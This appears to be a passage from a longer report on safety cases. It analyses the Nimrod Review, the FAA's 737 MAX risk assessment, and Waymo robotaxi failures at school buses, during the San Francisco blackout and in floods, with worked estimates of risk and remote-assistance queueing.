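This happened largely because people approved documents they had not read. QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and it had left a relatively junior person to manage the project. It also never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the result. Each organisation could assume that another had done the checking.

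The people who knew about the leaks had too little say in the assessment. Haddon-Cave criticised the ministry's team for not involving the aircraft's operators enough while BAE Systems was assessing the hazards. Baber told the inquest that nobody had told him the number of leaks was rising, which he called a "really serious failure". The source for his remark is press coverage copied into a thread on a pilots' forum, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

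Almost everyone involved also believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a record is evidence of safety, but the aircraft kept changing during those years. For its first decade the Nimrod had no extension to the duct, and for its first two it had no permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. Leaks were also much rarer in 1980 than in 2000. The years without a disaster were therefore better evidence that the older aircraft was safe than that the Nimrod of 2004 was.

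A safety audit might have exposed the contradiction, but the ministry had stopped full airworthiness audits during a reorganisation that began in 1998. That year a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the Nimrod's safety. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus", and the ministry later disbanded the inspectorate. Over the same period, the part of the ministry responsible for maintaining aircraft had orders to cut its costs by 20%, while wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for flights.

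### The defence of those responsible

In his defence, Baber told Haddon-Cave that his superiors had at times shown a "lack of supervision", and that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a level of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that the cuts and reorganisations partly explained Baber's failures, but he did not think they excused them. At the inquest Baber also blamed the original design, which put fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe. He was right about the design, but the safety case was meant to find such flaws.

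BAE Systems resisted the criticism, and Haddon-Cave called it "a company in denial", according to a newspaper report archived by News Sniffer as *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. On the day the review appeared, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised to the families in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009). Some critics think Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people. A campaigner's website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, defends Baber and argues that airworthiness began to decline before 1998.

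Haddon-Cave disagreed with the coroner, who had said the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". He thought the problems came from structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference. He was certain that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

That may be a little too confident, because a competent team could still have missed the overflow. But the team would have had a much better chance if H73 had included a figure for how often they expected fuel to escape. Nobody can check the word "improbable" against 3.5 leaks per thousand flying hours, but anyone with the maintenance records could have seen that a figure was out of date, even without understanding the rest of the safety case.

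### The 737 MAX after the first crash

The Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s airliner, entered service in May 2017. Its larger engines made it less stable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates the aircraft is meeting the air at too steep an angle. A fault in a single sensor could trigger it.

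This happened on 29 October 2018 on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep the nose up, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after 18 months of investigation.

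Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It required crews to follow the existing "runaway stabilizer" procedure if the stabiliser, the part of the tail that tilts the nose up or down, moved without a command. The directive listed nine signs that might accompany the fault but did not mention MCAS, although an earlier draft had. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, later said officials had removed the reference because an unfamiliar name could confuse pilots in an emergency, and because the role of MCAS in the crash was still unclear.

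Boeing sent airlines a description of MCAS three days later, after many of them had asked for one. Most MAX pilots learned only then that the system existed.

### The estimate of 15 crashes

The FAA issued the directive before it did the full risk assessment. Its procedures allow this when a problem looks urgent, according to the National Academies, which reviewed the FAA's method. The full assessment uses the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which combines the possible hazards with the fleet's age and use, the statistical pattern of failures and the outcomes of past events.

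The FAA completed the analysis in December 2018, about a month after the crash. It assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a service life of about 45 years. If nobody corrected the problem, the FAA expected 15.4 fatal accidents over that time, an average of one every three years (Marco News, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019).

The estimate also depended on how pilots would respond. The FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (Polek, 2019), an article for the aviation news outlet AIN.

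The accident estimate depends heavily on that figure. If the 15.4 accidents already allow for one crew in 100 failing to react in time, the FAA must have expected about 1,540 malfunctions over the life of the fleet. The same number of malfunctions would cause 154 accidents if ten crews in 100 failed, and 770 if half of them did. Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often a sensor breaks, but in December 2018 there was very little experience of how airline pilots responded to this fault.

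### Why the aircraft kept flying

The public did not hear about the estimate for a year, until the House committee released the analysis on 11 December 2019, FlightGlobal reported. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft at once. He said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a forecast, and that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten fatal accidents or fewer.

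"It was clear from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed," an FAA representative replied in the Washington Examiner's *Clear from the beginning*, adding that the analysis had only helped the agency choose a response. The representative also said that such studies often overstate the risk. Crews around the world had also received instructions for handling the fault. At the hearing, Dickson defended the FAA's data-based decision tools, which he credited with making American airspace so safe.

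The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a software fix that both expected to be quick, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The lifetime total of 15 accidents was therefore less relevant to the decision than the risk over the next few months.

The risk over that shorter period can be estimated, though this is not the FAA's own calculation. An average of 15.4 accidents in 45 years is 0.34 per year, so a full fleet of 4,800 would be expected to have about 0.13 accidents in four and a half months. The MAX had been in service for less than two years, so the actual fleet was far smaller. If a tenth of the planned aircraft were flying, the expected number would fall to about 0.013, or roughly one chance in 80 of another crash before the fix arrived.

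An 80-to-1 chance of losing a full airliner is high by the standards of modern aviation, but it explains how conscientious officials could see a forecast of 15 crashes and decide to wait. Their decision depended on the assumption that nearly every crew would cope.

### What the second crash showed about pilots

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. As in the Lion Air crash 132 days earlier, MCAS had pushed the nose down. Authorities grounded the MAX worldwide within days.

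The one-in-80 chance makes a serious underestimate a better explanation than bad luck for one more crash. The accident rate also suggests an underestimate. When the MAX stopped flying, it had suffered roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights, according to unofficial industry figures in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. At that rate, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying four times a day, would have 15 crashes in about 13 months rather than 45 years. Two accidents are too few for a precise rate, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would give 15 crashes in about nine years.

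This does not prove that the assumption about pilots was wrong, since the sensors might also have failed more often than expected. Calculating the share of crews who fail also requires knowing how many faced the fault and landed safely, not just how many crashed. The evidence against the assumption comes more from what the pilots had to deal with.

Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that a fault in MCAS looked different from an ordinary runaway stabiliser. Pilots therefore took longer to recognise which procedure they needed. The directive listed many possible signs that did not identify the fault, and it required no training. It was written as if crews already knew the correct response.

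Endsley also criticised the directive for omitting MCAS, as did the committee. The omission was a mistake, but it probably explains less of the second crash than the lack of training does. By March 2019 airlines had had Boeing's description of MCAS for four months, and the press had covered it widely. Knowing that the system existed was evidently not enough to ensure that pilots responded correctly within seconds.

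Some people at Boeing had seen the problem before the aircraft entered service. In a June 2016 internal email, an employee's one safety concern was that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. The committee's staff also describe a test in which a Boeing pilot encountered a "catastrophic" 10-second scenario. These records gave Boeing a reason to doubt the assumption long before the FAA relied on it.

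Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the original certification complied with the rules. The committee's staff answered that the rules need repair if a compliant aircraft type can crash twice in less than five months. After the report was released, Boeing told CBS News that it had learned "many hard lessons", and the FAA promised to work with the committee on improvements.

The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, examined the assumptions in the MAX's original safety assessments and made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. In 2022 an expert committee proposed 13 changes to the risk assessment process, although the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the committee.

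The FAA recalculated the frequency within weeks of a single accident and correctly predicted more crashes, but it didn't test the most important figure, the share of crews who would fail. It could have repeated the calculation with five or ten crews in 100 failing, then put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator to see which figure was realistic. The driverless shuttle's operator should do the same before relying on a remote operator to stop the vehicle in time.

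## Waymo and school buses: a rising rate, a fix and further violations

In the autumn of 2025, robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo began driving past stopped school buses more often. Waymo noticed the increase, traced it to a software release and corrected the software about two months after most of the fleet had received that release. Its cars continued to pass stopped school buses that winter, and in November 2026 federal investigators were still investigating why.

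An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign when it stops for children. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The rules for wider roads vary.

### How the August release made cars drive on

Waymo described the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Waymo's software has features that stop the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. For example, a robotaxi should move if it is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out. These features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem.

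On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a software version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September it had deployed this version widely. A robotaxi running it would stop, or start to stop, for a school bus with flashing lights. The software would then calculate from the new predictions that the car might be obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. It put clearing the way ahead of waiting, so the car would drive on while the stop arm was still out.

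The engineers had not changed the features for priority vehicles. Those features had worked safely only because the old predictions rarely, if ever, classified a waiting robotaxi as an obstacle to a school bus. Bloomfield and colleagues have this kind of dependence in mind when they ask operators to work out what else a change affects.

### Two descriptions of 22 September

In the first known event of this kind, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then continued before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo found the event through field monitoring (its own checks on how the cars drive in service). The police issued no citation. Engineers did not connect the event with the August release until later.

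On the same date, a Waymo car drove around a school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened investigation PE25013, describes the manoeuvre. The car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered right to avoid the corner of the bus, turned left across the front and drove away down the other side. It passed the crossing control arm, close to children getting off, and then the stop arm.

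The event in Waymo's report may not be the one in Atlanta. The report gives no city and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, whereas the car in Atlanta stopped first. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's explanation that the Atlanta car approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If that is right, the car failed to recognise that it had to wait, rather than recognising it and then driving on to clear the way, so a correction to the priority-vehicle features might not have prevented the event.

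### Who noticed the increase

NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from the media and opened PE25013 on 17 October. The agency considered it highly likely that similar events had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta event also prompted the Austin school district in Texas to review its videos. The district had put cameras on all 519 buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The camera system flags possible violations, staff at the contractor BusPatrol discard the doubtful ones, and the district's police decide whether to cite the vehicle's owner. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported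 any problem with Waymo. The videos eventually showed 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

Meanwhile, Waymo's engineers were analysing an increase in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out, and in October they found the cause.

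Waymo's engineers could easily have misread the increase, because all four reasons for a rising rate were present. The software had changed, the new school year had put thousands of buses back on the road, Waymo was expanding its service, and people in Austin had started looking for violations in videos that nobody had searched for Waymo cars before. A count of violations could not have separated these causes. The engineers found the fault by studying what the cars did in individual events.

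The Austin cameras mattered because hardly anyone else was recording violations. The cars had hit nobody, so the federal crash-reporting order did not apply. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) suggests that the cameras partly explain why most known violations come from Austin. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations, but this is reassuring only if the district could detect them.

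### The hotfix and the recall

On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to deploy a correction as a hotfix, without waiting for the next regular release. A day earlier, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, the school district's lawyer had written to Waymo asking it to pay $2,100 in fines and act immediately. Waymo's chronology does not mention the letter or NHTSA's inquiry, so it is unclear whether outside pressure sped up the decision.

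Waymo installed the hotfix gradually between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The update also included other improvements to how the cars handle school buses.

Releasing an update in stages limits the harm if the update introduces a new fault, but when it corrects a known danger, the cars without it remain dangerous. Waymo finished installing the update 56 days after the first known event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

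In an email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it would file a recall for the fix. Waymo's Safety Board decided to do so on 2 December, and the company filed recall 25E084 eight days later. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The recall therefore didn't change the vehicles, but it put the cause and the remedy on public record, which allowed NHTSA to check later whether the remedy had worked.

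### Violations during and after the rollout

In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers complained that five of the 19 violations had occurred after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of a car and was still in the road when the car passed a bus. The lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

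They were right about the speed. However, the last of the five violations was on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so all five cars may still have had the old software. To find out whether the hotfix had failed, an investigator would need to know which version each car was running. NHTSA asked Waymo for this on 3 December in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

Violations after 17 November are a better test. The district reported a twentieth citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) gives the dates of four more, and federal investigators identified another on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing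 an Austin school bus* (2026) reports one on 25 March.

| Date of violation | Stage of the correction | Known violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Before the rollout | 14 |
| After 5 November, up to 14 November | During the rollout | 5 |
| Reported by 1 December | After the rollout | 1 |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | After the rollout | 3 |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | After the rollout | 2 |
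| 25 March | After the rollout | 1 |

Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin count cannot confirm this, because the result depends on how many weeks schools were closed. Before the rollout ended, the district was recording about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, it would have recorded about 12 in the eight weeks to mid-January if schools had been open throughout, and the probability of six or fewer would be about 5%. If the Thanksgiving and Christmas closures removed three of those weeks, the expected number falls to 7.5 and the probability of six or fewer rises to 38%.

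Some violations seem to have had a different cause all along. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault in the August release, although Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. At least seven of Austin's violations must therefore have had another cause or remained unexplained. Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release.

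In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars for four hours and later said it had been collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that its engineers also wanted the cars to recognise a bus's signals better, which the change to the priority-vehicle features would not achieve. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed the test.

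### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The hotfix could not have removed the cause of the violation on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes it.

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, an Austin school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. It had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

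The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, where people advise the cars from a distance. While the car waited for an answer, another driver passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The driver behind the car did the same.

The children faced the same hazard as in September. However, the car stopped and did not try to clear the way until a person wrongly told it that the signals were off. Anyone who only counted violations would have attributed this one to a failed hotfix. The event also shows a weakness in the software, which needed help to recognise flashing lights in daylight.

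The NTSB's preliminary report did not explain the wrong answer. Nothing in the report points to overload, which is one possible cause of such mistakes. Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo what role remote assistants played at school buses and what criteria they used.

The NTSB opened its investigation, case HWY26FH007, on 23 January. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the findings are due in early 2027. The agency is also investigating the violation of 25 March. It can establish causes and issue recommendations but cannot force Waymo to make changes.

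### Violations per mile and per bus

The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the August release span 50 days, from 25 September to 14 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14.3 million miles in that time, so the rate was 12 ÷ 14.3 = 0.84 citations per million miles.

This figure is of little use for judging the hazard. The cars drove most of those miles with no school bus nearby, since they also run at night, at weekends and in the middle of the school day. The rate would fall if Waymo added night trips and rise every August when schools reopen, even if the cars behaved the same way around buses.

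The right exposure is the number of times a car meets a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for every vehicle. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said publicly only that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The effect of that vagueness is easy to work out:

| Assumed encounters per week | Encounters in 50 days | Encounters per citation |
|---|---|---|
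| 2,000 | 14,300 | about 1,200 |
| 5,000 | 35,700 | about 3,000 |
| 9,000 | 64,300 | about 5,400 |

All three rows probably understate how often Waymo's cars broke the law. The encounters are from the whole country, while the citations come mainly from places that could detect violations. Peña also did not define an encounter. If he included buses that were moving or had their lights off, some of the encounters gave the cars no chance to commit a violation.

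Data from Austin alone would give a more reliable rate, because every school bus there has cameras. An analyst would divide the violations there by the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered, and then do the same for each software version.

### The request to suspend service

In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Pickford said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Atlanta's schools also asked for a pause at school times.

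Waymo's main defence, made in December, was that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, as Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) reports. Human drivers do often pass school buses illegally, 42 million times a year according to a survey-based estimate from a national association of school transport directors. On 12 January five of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus had human drivers.

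Illegal passing also rarely kills anyone. The Verge cites an NHTSA count of 61 deaths between 2000 and 2023. If drivers illegally passed buses 42 million times in each of those 24 years, there was one death for about every 16.5 million violations. Even if the survey overstated violations tenfold, a few dozen violations by Waymo would be very unlikely to kill a child. Waymo also says its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

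But testing the claim that Waymo's cars are better than human drivers requires a violation rate for both. Pickford said that the district had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers, 24 of them to Waymo, or about 0.3%. Waymo's cars therefore did better than average only if they made up more than 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses. School Transportation News reports a similar figure, 7,000, as a yearly total. If Pickford was also using a yearly figure, Waymo's share of the violations was larger than 0.3%, because its 24 citations came in five months.

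Pickford instead compared Waymo with human drivers who received a citation in the first semester, about 98% of whom did not receive a second. This is unfair to Waymo in one way, since one person meets far fewer school buses than a fleet does and has fewer chances to reoffend. Still, a driver who has paid a fine can be more careful the next morning. Waymo's cars share software, so they can all repeat a mistake until the company corrects it.

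The average death rate may also understate the danger in Austin. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) reports that children were visible in seven of the 22 videos that reporters had counted by early January. Nobody knows whether that share is higher or lower for human drivers.

Two academic critics thought Waymo should have agreed to the pause, which the district had requested for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, understated its length when she told The Verge that Waymo would have had to stop for only 45 minutes in the morning and 45 in the afternoon. Koopman wrote that Waymo was choosing "to gamble with children's lives". Waymo could reply that during a pause its passengers would have taken other cars, and that by its own figures human drivers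 cause five times as many injury crashes.

A full suspension was hard to justify on these numbers, but Waymo had less drastic options. Once its safety committee had approved the hotfix on 30 October, Waymo knew which cars still had the fault. It could have kept those cars off the road at school times for the two and a half weeks until the rollout ended. After the December violations, it could have routed cars away from streets with school bus stops, or programmed them to stay stopped until the stop arm retracted, regardless of a remote assistant's answer. Measures like these would also have protected children while Waymo and the district argued over whose risk estimate was right.

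### The recall query

NHTSA closed PE25013 in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. The query, RQ26006, opened on 6 November and covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will now look for their causes and decide whether the remedy was adequate. If it was not, the agency can press for a new or wider recall.

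The finding that a majority of incidents came after the hotfix is less damaging to Waymo than it sounds, because NHTSA had almost a year of incidents to count after the hotfix, and the August release had been in wide use for only about two months before it. Suppose NHTSA found 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the hotfix rollout ended and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school. Most incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 1. The real totals are confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates.

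Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, excluding the summer holidays. With no citations in 20 weeks, the upper limit on the citation rate at 95% confidence is 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate Austin recorded in autumn 2025. If Austin's police were still checking videos and issuing citations as before, this is good evidence that the cars improved.

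The November hotfix cannot account for all of the improvement, since violations continued for at least four months after it. Peña told a Senate hearing in early 2026 that Waymo was examining each incident and developing further fixes, some of which were already in the software. A later change may therefore have reduced violations more than the recall fix did. To check this, NHTSA would have to compare violations per stopped bus before the August release, between that release and the hotfix, over the following winter, and since March. Its information request covered only the period up to 3 December 2025, so it would need later figures from Waymo.

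## Waymo in a blackout, floods and closed freeways

The rise in school bus violations began with a change to Waymo's own software. Over the following year, its cars also had trouble with a power cut, heavy rain and roadworks, none of which the company had caused. Each time, the cars relied on an assumption about their surroundings that was usually true.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction until someone answers. The wait is short when few cars ask at once.

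Three days later, Waymo published its first analysis, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these requests in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

At a hearing in January, Waymo refused to disclose how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In a filing to California's utilities commission on 30 January, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of those stops had other causes, such as congestion, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times,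 according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

Waymo's filing describes few problems before about 5 p.m., when requests surged. The company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. The city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) show earlier problems. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. From about 3 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Another stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

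The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo. It was therefore clear before the blackout that the hotline could not cope when many people needed it at once.

### Why the requests overwhelmed the assistants

Suppose a company has 400 cars in a city and ten remote assistants. If each request takes 30 seconds, the assistants can answer 20 a minute between them. These figures are invented, but Waymo probably had a similar number of cars per assistant. It had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, and more than 2,500 cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

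On an ordinary evening, each car requests help once every 40 minutes of driving, so ten requests arrive every minute. If requests arrive independently, fewer than one in 25 has to wait, usually for a few seconds, according to a standard queueing formula (Erlang C).

In a blackout the cars meet one dark signal after another, and each moving car sends a request for help once every ten minutes. The fleet now sends 40 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can answer. The queue grows until 200 cars are standing still and the other 200 are sending only 20 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle. Each stopped car then waits ten minutes for an answer. A fourfold increase in how often each moving car requests help has lengthened the wait from seconds to minutes.

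The size of the fleet matters just as much:

| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute at first | Cars standing still | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 5 | about 30 seconds |
| 400 | 40 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 80 | 600 | 30 minutes |

Ten assistants can keep at most 200 cars moving, regardless of fleet size. A confirmation check that works for a fleet of 100 can therefore fail badly at 400, and the company can't predict that failure from how well the check worked in earlier outages.

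Real delays can be worse than in this example. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law scholar Smith points out that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may need to free cars in a particular order. Smith also suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

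CBS News gives a different explanation, that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with Waymo. Waymo's filing mentions only the backlog. If some cars did lose contact, more assistants would not have helped them.

### Log entries that assume independence

A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several things fail together. A hazard log can list the right frequency for each car without showing that several cars could fail together.

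Suppose that, according to the log for the 400 cars, a car gets stuck waiting for an answer on one evening in a hundred. If cars get stuck independently, about four are stuck on a typical evening, and the chance of 20 or more is below one in ten million. But the log would give the same figure if a power cut stopped all 400 cars on one evening in a hundred and none got stuck on the other evenings. A company that planned for the average would then have a recovery crew for only four cars on the evening when all 400 were stuck.

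The severity changes too, because other drivers can steer around one stationary car, but 200 can keep a fire engine from reaching a fire. The log therefore needs a separate entry for the power cut, with its own frequency and an estimate of how many cars it would stop. In estimating that frequency, analysts should count the 1,593 stops as one event, just as the shuttle's six failures from one dirty camera count as one.

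Reviewers also need to check whether the event that creates a hazard would also disable the controls for it. In San Francisco, the surge in requests slowed the remote assistants and the hotline that emergency services use when a car is in the way. Waymo's own facilities also lost power. The driverless shuttle's log lists a remote operator as a control for failures to yield. If a log lists that control for ten hazards, a single outage can weaken the protection against all ten.

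### Corrections after the blackout

By the end of January, Waymo had an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and could mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing that cars in such a region need not contact remote assistance at all. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training.

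This change addresses the cause of the queue, because cars that don't ask for confirmation can't overload the human assistants. It also removes a check that Waymo had added out of caution. A human answer doesn't guarantee safety, as the assistant's mistake at a school bus in January showed, but Waymo has not published collision rates at dark signals with and without confirmation.

No blackout of similar size has yet tested the correction. Waymo cars stalled in large numbers again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked California for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The alert and the regional marking were both designed for dark signals, so they would have helped little if holiday crowds also caused a surge of requests.

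California now requires robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Emergency services can also order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. These rules apply whatever the cause of the emergency, but a company can meet the two-minute limit only if its cars can move.

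### A car in a San Antonio creek

Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2026. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later.

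The software had been designed, in effect, as if slowing down were enough. On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

The report's chronology starts on 20 April. But on 4 April another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive in San Antonio, according to a local newspaper account in WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

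The definition of the defect may explain the omission. It covers only "higher speed roadways" and gives no speed threshold. If McCullough Avenue counts as a slower road, the event of 4 April falls outside the definition and the chronology is correct. One reason to limit the definition to faster roads is that a car is more likely to lose control when it enters water at higher speed. A recall also has to describe a specific fault, and the car on 4 April may have had a different one, or the water may have risen around it.

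A hazard log can word a hazard differently from a recall. The entry "car enters deep water at speed" would cover one event in April, while "car enters water it cannot cross" may cover two in 16 days, in one city with a few dozen cars. Two such events in so small a fleet are a good reason to reopen the entry, even before anyone knows whether they have the same cause.

Waymo introduced its weather restriction less than a day after the second event, so it could probably have acted as quickly after the first, and that might have made a difference. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area on 20 April, which could have triggered a restriction based on such warnings. Waymo may have reviewed the earlier event without publishing the result, but whatever it did then didn't keep the next car out of the creek.

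### Flooding after the restriction

The restriction depended on a warning arriving before any flooding. On 20 May, a month after the restriction began, an intense storm flooded parts of Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car got stuck in the water. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning and before the company's internal triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

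The same storm suggests that the recall had defined the defect too narrowly. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer, was in another Waymo that got stuck three times. According to her account in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), the car tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and finally, under a bridge, chose the lane with more water. A car that enters water at normal speed has probably failed to detect it, whereas the San Antonio car detected the water and kept going. A correction that only makes cars stop for water they have detected would address only the San Antonio failure.

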